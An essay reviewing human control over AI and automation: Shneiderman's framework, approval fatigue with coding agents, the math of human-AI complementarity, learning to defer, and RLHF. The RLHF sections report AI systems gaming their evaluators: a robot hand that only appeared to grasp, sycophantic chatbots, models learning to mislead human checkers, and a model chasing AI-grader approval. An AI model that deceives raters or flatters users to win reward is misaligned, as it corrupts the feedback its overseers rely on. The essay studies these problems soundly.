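The third premise is the least secure. Control helps a photographer whose camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it, but a driver who could control the airbag would be less safe. Shneiderman allows for such exceptions by describing high control with high automation as the goal "often, but not always". His definitions are a bigger problem for the premise. He says that reliability comes from technical practices such as testing and audit trails, safety from managers who invite reports of failures, and trustworthiness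 from independent oversight. A product could meet all three definitions without giving its user any control, so they can't show that control makes a system more reliable. Shneiderman supports the link with examples of successful products, which don't show how often products with as much human control have failed.

Designers should therefore aim to combine high automation with high human control only when a task is complex and not yet well understood, and a person has time to step in. They also have to judge correctly whether they understand the task, which Boeing's designers failed to do.

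### Control over a single function

When a photographer taps the screen to choose the focus, the camera stops choosing it, so for that one decision more human control means less automation. The camera as a whole still scores high on both because it combines many functions, some automatic and some left to the user.

Shneiderman comes close to accepting this. In remarks to the technology publication TechTalks, which also appear in The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), he rejected the idea of a "zero-sum game" between people and machines, but the designs he described have "high levels of automation for some tasks" and high human control for tasks that involve creativity or personal preference. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review of educational software, also points out that levels of control and automation can vary between features of the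 same system. Read this way, the framework is advice to divide work between people and machines function by function. That is sensible, but it is much the same advice as in the four-stage model of automation from 2000.

The objection is weaker for machines that amplify a person's action instead of choosing it. A surgical robot lets a surgeon cut more precisely than by hand, so more automation gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. A coding agent, however, makes choices itself. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks when working on production software, and these typically took the agent a minute or less. On prototypes, some let an agent run for 20 minutes or more. When mistakes mattered, developers kept control by using less automation, as we would expect if automation and control trade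 off on a single scale.

### Control without time or knowledge

A person can also have a means of control, such as an off switch, and be unable to use it in time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, "rendering their authority meaningless".

Users of coding agents have more time than that, but they don't always take it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Such actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve actions this way, so awareness of the danger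 evidently didn't ensure careful review. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, which could mean that nearly all the requests are safe. The company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the decline during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

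Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, perhaps because a plan concerns what they want, whereas a command concerns how a computer works. The same user may therefore have real control over the plan and only nominal control over the commands. Shneiderman's chart can't distinguish real from nominal control because he offers no way to measure control, though he called for objective measures in 2020. Without such measures, a company can add an "approve" button and claim high human control.

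### Cars, control centres and the process of control

Most of Shneiderman's examples are simple machines, such as cameras, lifts, thermostats and dishwashers. Each does only a few things, its users soon see the result, and most failures do little harm. A developer using a coding agent, by contrast, may not discover its mistake for months.

Shneiderman expects that by 2040 cars could combine high automation with high human control. Drivers would have less to do, while staff in regional centres would manage the flow of thousands of cars and change speed limits to suit the weather. But this would move control from drivers to those staff, and both count as human control on the chart.

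Human factors researchers have replied that the framework needs to describe the process by which people keep control, which involves watching what the automation does, adjusting it, and watching again. This takes attention, and other tasks compete for it. A display that gives one operator firm control can leave a busier or less experienced one with very little. In the plan for cars, drivers would have to keep looking out for new speed limits, and one who missed a sign could meet slow traffic around a blind bend. These researchers would let people move between levels of automation as their workload and circumstances change. They would also leave people out of some decisions. Older antivirus programs, for example, asked users what to do about each virus, which many could not judge, while newer ones isolate infected files automatically.

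Shneiderman answers that better interfaces can help users who make mistakes or ignore the controls, for instance by previewing what a system is about to do. For continuous, hazardous work, he wants control centres whose staff can see what is happening and what will happen next.

Other researchers suggest that control can be selective, which gives defenders a further answer. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. When Wu's team asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were firm limits, visible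 actions or reversible effects. A developer who can see and undo an agent's changes has less need to approve each one in advance.

This is a good answer when the work can be undone, but a developer can't undo a payment or the publication of private data. This answer also relies on people noticing when to interrupt. In the *Hedwig* survey, the most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21 respondents) and losing their own understanding of the code (12 of 21). Shneiderman himself lists deskilling and lapses in vigilance as unsolved problems. Staff in his control centres would do much the same job as the operator at the automated waterworks.

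### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman also asks designers to stop describing AI systems as "intelligent autonomous teammates" and call them "powerful tool-like appliances" instead. A tool can't be responsible for anything, so calling a system a tool makes it clear that a person is responsible. He thinks designers who stop trying to make computers imitate human colleagues will make better use of features that people lack, such as enormous databases and fast, precise sensors.

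Researchers who study human-AI teaming start with systems that can act without waiting for instructions. They define a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work and pursue a common goal. Fuller definitions add roles that change during the task, two-way communication, and trust. This definition fits some systems better than the word "tool" does. A rescue robot that finds a blocked corridor, tells its operator and starts on another room has taken part in planning the search. Its operator needs to be able to predict when it will do so.

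But much of the research on AI teammates concerns less ambitious systems. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers with experiments on human-AI teams. AI had an advisory role in 32 studies and a managerial role in two. Most often, people accepted or rejected a recommendation. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of the reviewed work examines an assistant under human command, with the user starting every exchange. Shneiderman could call such an assistant a tool without changing anything in the experiments. Hughes and Habli find that existing definitions don't clearly distinguish a teammate from a tool, and they doubt that findings about one type of team apply to another.

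Xu takes a middle position, describing AI as "tool + collaborator". He thinks an AI system can collaborate because it can interpret its user's state and start actions itself. He also considers the critics' concerns valid, and insists that people keep the leading role and final authority. This leaves open how much an AI collaborator may do while the person leading it is busy. If an agent takes 100 actions and that person reads none of them, their authority is only formal, whether we call the agent a collaborator or a tool.

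### Accuracy and authority

One reason to keep people in charge is that they improve the result, by catching errors or supplying knowledge that the machine lacks. The other is that they have a right to decide. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon correctly recommends, and voters may choose a worse budget than a panel of economists would. Once a machine does better without a person's help, only the second reason still applies, because it does not depend on the person being more accurate.

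Leaders of AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

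Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He opposes letting AI govern society, but sees large benefits in letting it complete some tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

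In these statements, all three men base the case for human control on authority rather than on AI's mistakes. The harder question is which decisions count as tasks. Driving a car is a fairly clear case, because the driver's wish to steer matters little compared with a pedestrian's life. It is less clear whether distributing a country's income is a task, although Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* raised the possibility that AI systems might one day do it.

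The two reasons also call for different designs. A designer concerned with accuracy should put people where they catch errors, while one concerned with authority should let them choose the goals and limits, even if they never catch an error. Shneiderman's pain pump does some of both, since the patient decides when she needs relief and the machine prevents an overdose. Few developers care about their right to approve each command, so accuracy is almost the only reason to require those approvals. A clerk has no personal right to decide a stranger's loan, but the applicant may have a claim to a decision by a person who can answer for it. That claim, as well as accuracy, can justify laws that require human oversight.

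Authority is also of little use to people who don't understand what they are deciding. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. A parliament in that position could keep its legal power over an AI system but be unable to tell whether the system was carrying out its wishes.

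## Formal conditions for a person and a model to beat either alone

Keeping a person in charge to improve accuracy makes sense only if the person and the AI together get more cases right than the AI alone. Several groups of researchers have worked out mathematically when this can happen, mostly for yes-or-no questions with a right answer, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture.

### Eight patterns of reliance

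*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines augmentation and synergy for cases where, for example, a doctor writes down a diagnosis, looks at the AI's, and then makes a final decision. There is augmentation if the final decision is more likely to be right than the doctor's first diagnosis, and synergy if it is also more likely to be right than the AI's.

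Each of the three judgements can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns:

| Doctor first | AI | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Final decision against AI alone | Final decision against doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Same | Same |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Gain | Gain |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Loss | Same |
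| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | Same | Gain |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Same | Loss |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | Gain | Same |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Loss | Loss |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Same | Same |

Some of these names are confusing, because here a doctor can "over-rely" on correct advice. The table's two right-hand columns matter more than the names.

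To compare the team with the AI, split the team's right answers into those the AI also got right and those it got wrong. Then split the AI's right answers into those the team kept and those it lost. The cases that both got right appear in both totals and cancel out, which leaves:

*team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the AI is wrong and the final decision right − share where the AI is right and the final decision wrong*

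By the same subtraction, the team outperforms the doctor alone if the AI's advice leads her to correct more mistakes than it causes.

If the doctor always keeps a diagnosis that she and the AI agree on, two of the eight patterns disappear. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy then occurs if and only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when she gives way to it. If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the first condition is enough.

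### The break-even point

An AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person checks all of its answers and fixes 60 of the 100 errors. If she also wrongly overrides 5% of the right answers, she loses 45 and the team gets 915 right. If she overrides 8%, she loses 72 and the team gets 888, which is fewer than the AI gets alone. The team and the AI alone do equally well when she overrides 60 of the 900 right answers, or about 6.7%.

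Suppose a new AI gets 990 of 1,000 answers right. If the person still catches 60% of the errors, she fixes six of the ten, so she breaks even if she overrides six of the 990 right answers, or about 0.6%. If she overrides 5% of them, a rate at which she was still useful with the old AI, the number of right answers falls from 990 to about 940 or 950. Her judgement is as good as before, but 57% of her overrides were right with the old AI and only 11% are right with the new one, because nearly all of the new AI's answers are correct.

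The break-even rate is the share of the AI's right answers that a person can wrongly override before the two together do worse than the AI alone. It equals the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects, multiplied by the number of errors and divided by the number of right answers. As a model improves, its overseer has to override it much more selectively to avoid making the results worse.

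The example's fixed catch rate of 60% is generous, because people may catch fewer errors as a model improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around target letters, and they accepted more of its false alarms as its accuracy rose. People can also miss things simply because they are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when 1% of cases had cancer, readers of mammograms missed cancers that they found when half did. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research showing that people override a more reliable machine less often but still rely on it less than its reliability warrants. An overseer's catch rate may therefore fall while her override rate stays above break-even.

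*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, the person and the AI share some of their evidence. The person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of her own view, so she counts the shared evidence twice. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, the AI always helps her. With more overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and beyond a further limit the pair never outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

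In one of their illustrations, 67% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. Their formulas imply that the AI harms her decisions until its evidence is about 0.7 times as precise as hers. The pair then beats either alone until the AI's evidence is about 1.1 times as precise, after which the AI does better by itself. If the person keeps making the same mistake, an improving AI always ends up doing better alone. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would add value however good the AI was, as long as she had some evidence the AI lacked. The model therefore gives as much reason to train people to use AI better as to replace them.

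### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues counted reliance patterns in seven studies in which clinicians gave a judgement before and after seeing an AI's. Five of the studies used a simulated AI, while the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real ones. Their counts yield these rates:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right AI answers overridden | Break-even |
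|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

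All seven studies show augmentation, but only the last three show synergy, and in those three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the knee study, the radiologists fixed 203 of the AI's errors and overrode 249 of its right answers. (Across a wider range of experiments, people with AI also failed to achieve synergy on average, according to the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*.)

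Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap": a strong AI can prevent synergy by making people correct it less. They suggest that people come to rely on it too much. But in the four studies without synergy, their counts show that clinicians mostly did worse than the AI because they trusted it too little. They abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 169 times, and stuck to a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right 1,339 times. The radiologists in the knee study corrected 66% of the AI's errors, more than the 42% in the colorectal study, where there was synergy. A strong AI does make synergy harder, but here the cause looks more like the break-even arithmetic than a loss of vigilance. The seven studies also involved different tasks and clinicians, so they can't show what would happen to one group as its AI improved.

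### No free lunch

A hospital could combine the doctor's and the AI's judgements by a fixed rule, such as averaging their probabilities for a disease, instead of leaving the final decision to the doctor. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no such rule is safe in every situation, even if both are well calibrated. A doctor is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom she gives a 40% chance of disease, 40% have it.

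A small example built by their method shows what can go wrong. The doctor, the model and the averaging rule each diagnose disease when their figure is above 50%:

| Patients | Doctor | Model | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 90% | 65% | Healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Ill |
| 27 | 100% | 90% | 95% | Ill |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 65% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Ill |
| 27 | 90% | 100% | 95% | Ill |

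The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 40% to five patients, and two of them are ill. The doctor and the model each make five mistakes in 64 cases, but averaging their estimates produces six. The model's 90% is correct across all the patients who get it, but badly wrong for the three of them to whom the doctor gives 40%. Calibration describes each party separately, but how well a rule for combining their estimates works depends on how those estimates are related.

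The theorem covers any deterministic rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers, when the only aim is accuracy. If such a rule is never less accurate than the worse party in any situation, it must always follow the same party. For any other rule, the proof finds, for each party, a set of probabilities at which the rule contradicts that party, and constructs a situation in which the party is right. Mixing these situations produces one in which the rule is less accurate than every party.

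The one useful exception is that the rule can safely follow a calibrated party who is completely certain, at 0% or 100%. A hospital could therefore let one party decide and let the other overrule only obvious mistakes. This also avoids the break-even problem, because an overseer who overrides only when she is rightly certain never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so even one correction in 1,000 cases is a gain. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because the other party's judgement may be evidence that the case is among the 5% where the confident party is wrong.

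The theorem shows that every way of combining judgements fails in some possible situation, but a rule could still work in most real hospitals. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers. It also doesn't hold for every way of scoring forecasts. When the penalty is the squared error of a probability, the average of the two forecasts never does worse than the less accurate party.

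Amin and colleagues also identify two ways around this problem. The first is for the person and the model to make independent errors. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has about a 6.5% chance of being ill. If their errors are independent, a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance. But nobody can assume that a doctor and a model trained on doctors' records err independently. The second way is to collect data on how the two perform on the same cases, and to learn from it which one to trust in which cases.

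### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, the system decides who handles each case. It has two parts, a classifier that gives answers and a "rejector" that either lets the classifier answer or passes the case to a person, who answers alone. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, train the two parts together to minimise:

*share of cases the classifier keeps and gets wrong + share it passes on and the person gets wrong*

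Developers can add a penalty for each kind of mistake, or cap the share of cases the person receives. Training the parts together lets the classifier specialise in the cases the person won't handle, even if it does badly on the others.

The ideal rejector passes a case to the person if she is at least as likely to be right about it as the best possible classifier (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*). Suppose the AI that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right can pick out 150 doubtful ones, of which it would get 80 right. If the person would get 120 of those right, the team scores 940. She reads 150 cases instead of 1,000 and cannot override the AI's right answers on the other 850. But she judges the doubtful cases without seeing the AI's opinion, so the two never combine what they know. The gain also disappears if the system picks the wrong cases. If she would get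 only 70 of the 150 right, the team scores 890.

Finding the best split is computationally hard. Mozannar and colleagues prove this for linear systems, in which the classifier and the rejector each add up weighted features of a case and compare the total with a cutoff. Without deferral, if a perfect linear classifier exists, a computer can find it efficiently. With deferral, even when some pair of linear parts would make no mistakes at all, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin. (The proof assumes that two classes of computing problems, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

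This result concerns the worst case, and developers can often do well in practice. Mozannar and colleagues also give a method that finds the exact best split of the training data for moderately sized problems, and a faster approximation for larger ones. The data may be a more practical obstacle, because training requires the person's answer and the true answer for the same cases, and both are expensive to collect.

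### Errors that people and models share

People often start using a model before anyone has such data. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a forecaster who knows how good her own forecasts are and can see how the AI's forecasts compare with them, but has only a rough idea of how the AI's forecasts relate to outcomes. They ask when she can use the AI in a way guaranteed to improve on ignoring it.

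For forecasts scored by squared error, with normally distributed errors, they derive an exact condition:

*largest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's < smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth × share of the variance in her forecasts that is error*

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. If the AI's forecasts are positively related to the truth, the condition always holds when the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors tend to go the same way, the AI has to be better, or the forecaster worse, for the condition to hold. For example, if the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5 and 40% of the variance in her forecasts is error, the covariance between their errors has to stay below 0.2. Expert forecasters therefore have the most trouble meeting the condition. If the forecaster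 knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to hers and to the truth, nearly any new information in them would help. Byun and Wilder compare the team only with the person alone, so their condition is for guaranteed augmentation, and synergy would require more.

They then compared the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models, with people's. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 would mean they always erred together. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. The models did not naturally make the kind of errors that would guarantee an improvement over either alone.

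Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that asked the model to correct likely human errors, argue against the obvious view or rely on different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task they report turned a positive correlation negative. In that case, a contrarian prompt on the social science forecasts lowered the correlation to −0.34, and adding the AI's forecast to the best human-only forecast cut the squared error by about 6%. On ForecastBench, the same prompt halved the correlation but barely improved the combined forecast.

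The 0.96 figure probably overstates how alike people and models think. When an event that everyone considered unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, whatever their reasoning. The social science result is harder to dismiss this way, but it is also much weaker. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, and greater accuracy alone would not make their remaining errors less like people's.

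### Fatigue, learning and cost

Most of this theory assumes that the person's performance is constant. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and limits on their availability among the things its analysis leaves out, though both are common. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. A system that had learned when to defer from a radiologist's early-morning performance would send her too many cases by noon. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks how often the expert has recently been right and adjusts what it sends. It beat standard methods on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. In real use, somebody would also have to check the expert's recent answers.

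People also learn, which could raise or lower the break-even point. An overseer who learns where the AI tends to fail will catch more errors and override fewer correct answers, but she may not notice when the AI changes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an AI became less reliable during the experiment, and only six of 48 participants reported noticing before the researchers asked about changes.

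The definition of synergy also gives every mistake the same weight. With the AI that gets 990 cases right, an overseer who fixes six errors but overrides about 50 right answers lowers the team's accuracy. A hospital might still want her if each error she fixes would have done more than about eight times as much harm as each one she introduces, for example if the AI's errors are missed cancers and hers lead to a second scan. The hospital also has to pay for her time. If she overrides only 0.3% of the right answers, the team gets 993 cases right, but at two minutes a case, the hospital pays for more than 33 hours of checking to gain three right answers.

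## Machine-learning experiments with people in the training loop

A person who adds little by checking an accurate model can still improve the next version by helping to train it. Her time is expensive in training too, so researchers have looked for ways for models to learn more from each answer. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2022), Eduardo Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues sort these methods by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person will label. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system alternate quickly, and in machine teaching, the person chooses what to teach the system.

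### Active learning

Active learning systems often use uncertainty sampling, which means asking about the example whose answer the model is least sure of. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is:

*next example to label = the one whose estimated probability of "yes" is closest to 50%*

Suppose a grocer lines up 1,000 avocados from hardest to softest and wants a machine to learn where she draws the line between unripe and ripe. A system that uses uncertainty sampling would start by having her label number 500, in the middle. If she calls it unripe, everything harder must be unripe too, so the next one to label is number 750. Each label halves the range where her cut-off could be. The cut-off has 1,001 possible positions, including the two ends, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 positions, so ten labels chosen this way locate it as exactly as labelling all 1,000 would. Labelling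 ten avocados picked at random would leave an uncertain range of about 170 on average.

The saving disappears when one answer reveals little about other examples. To find a single rotten avocado that could be anywhere in the line, the grocer may have to check nearly all of them, whatever order the system chooses. Mistakes also reduce the saving. If she wrongly calls number 500 unripe, every later question will concern the wrong half of the line. A grocer who gets one label in ten wrong at random would answer all ten questions correctly 35% of the time, so the system has to ask some questions more than once. She may do even worse in practice, because the avocados the system is unsure about tend to be borderline cases that she finds hard too.

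A system can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. If it has learned that green avocados are unripe, it won't select varieties that stay green when ripe for labelling, and the grocer gets no chance to correct it. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019), David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace tested active learning on language tasks and found that it did not reliably beat labelling examples at random. Examples selected for one model also gave no consistent advantage to a different model trained on them later, which matters to companies that keep their data longer than their models.

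### Interactive machine learning and machine teaching

Active learning uses a person as a source of labels and need not show her what the system has learned, whereas interactive machine learning does. In Crayons, a program that Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described in 2003, a user can mark a hand, for example, by painting over part of a photograph. Within seconds she sees which other parts the program classifies as a hand, and she can paint over its mistakes. Much like a pilot, she sees the effect of each correction. People also seem to dislike having no say in the exchange. *Power to the People*, a 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people taught a robot that asked a constant stream of questions, and they found the interaction one-sided.

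Machine teaching gives the person the most control. A grocer who already knows her cut-off for ripeness can teach it to a program with two labels, one for the softest unripe avocado and one for the hardest ripe one. The computer scientist Xiaojin Zhu used a similar example in 2015 to show how much a good teacher can reduce the number of labels needed. But the teacher has to know how the program learns. Two labels are enough for a program that uses only softness, while one that also uses colour might learn to judge ripeness by some small difference in shade between the two avocados. Few doctors or translators could predict what a large neural network would learn from the examples they chose.

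### Learning from human preferences

Labels work best when a question has a right answer. Nobody can label the correct reply to a request for a birthday poem, but most people can say which of two poems they prefer. Developers use such comparisons to train a model in four steps:

1. The model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
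2. The developers assume that each answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other.
3. They train a second model, called the reward model, to give scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers that no person has seen.
4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning.

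The usual formula for the second step comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

*probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(A's score) ÷ (e^(A's score) + e^(B's score))*

If the two scores are equal, people should prefer A half the time. They should prefer it 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce strange text that scores highly but that nobody would choose.

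Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that this method needs little human time. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots or Atari games, and chose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true score. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also tried a form of active learning, asking people about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks.

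OpenAI then used human preferences to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues, who described the work in 2022, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some prompts and to rank four to nine answers to each of the others. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest one, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that called for using only a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

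### Limits of human raters

A reward model learns what raters like, which can differ from what the developers want. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters rewarded this behaviour because they were judging from the video.

In chatbots, the same problem can produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and that reward models trained on such choices sometimes scored the agreeable answer higher too. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited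 sycophancy.

Raters also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score, so it can't distinguish a careless rater from one with different tastes. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones. The reward model will score short answers slightly higher, and reinforcement learning will then push the model towards short answers, even for the 40% who prefer long ones.

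Useful feedback is even harder to get when raters cannot judge the work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not make the model more accurate at these tasks, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Giving raters more time or using raters with more expertise might have reduced the effect, but would also have made each comparison more expensive. Neither would help with work that no available expert can judge.

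### AI feedback, written principles and automatic checks

Developers now get much of their feedback from sources other than people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people's judgements of which answers were harmful with a model's. They wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and the researchers trained the reward model on its choices. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two kinds of feedback by training models to summarise texts. Readers preferred the summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from an earlier version 71% of the time. For the model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%, and the difference was not statistically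 significant.

Developers can do without judges where a program can check the answer. They run the model's code against tests, or compare its calculation with the known result, and reward the model if it is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, without human demonstrations of reasoning. It reported in January 2025 that the model's score on a hard school mathematics competition had risen from 16% to 71% during training.

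With these methods, people write principles and tests in advance instead of judging answers, so a mistake affects every answer that the principle or test applies to. A model can also learn to produce whatever an AI judge rates highly, as other models have with human judges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even when the user wanted something else. This is one reviewer's impression of a finished product, and it can't show how OpenAI trained the model.

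### Training for the user's result

Most preference training scores one answer at a time, which favours a model that answers immediately, even if it has to guess what the user wants. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. A standard model immediately wrote a program that also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. The CollabLLM model first asked which tool to use and how to handle errors, then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge of single answers preferred the standard model's response because it looked more complete.

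CollabLLM's training rewards each answer by its expected effect on the whole conversation:

*reward for an answer = average over simulated continuations of (success at the task − length penalty + interactivity score)*

Another language model, given the user's goal, plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate answer. The training program then scores the result, for example by comparing a finished document with the simulated user's target article. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to one point, and an AI judge gives the interactivity score, between zero and one. Simulating these later turns generally helped, and the researchers chose two turns to balance quality against the amount of computation.

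The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the same model given an instruction to ask questions. Scores for the work itself rose by an average of 18.5% across three tasks, but this is a relative increase from low starting scores. In the version they tested most fully, the share of hard mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. Interactivity rose by 46%, but this result is less informative because the training had rewarded interactivity and an AI judge again did the scoring.

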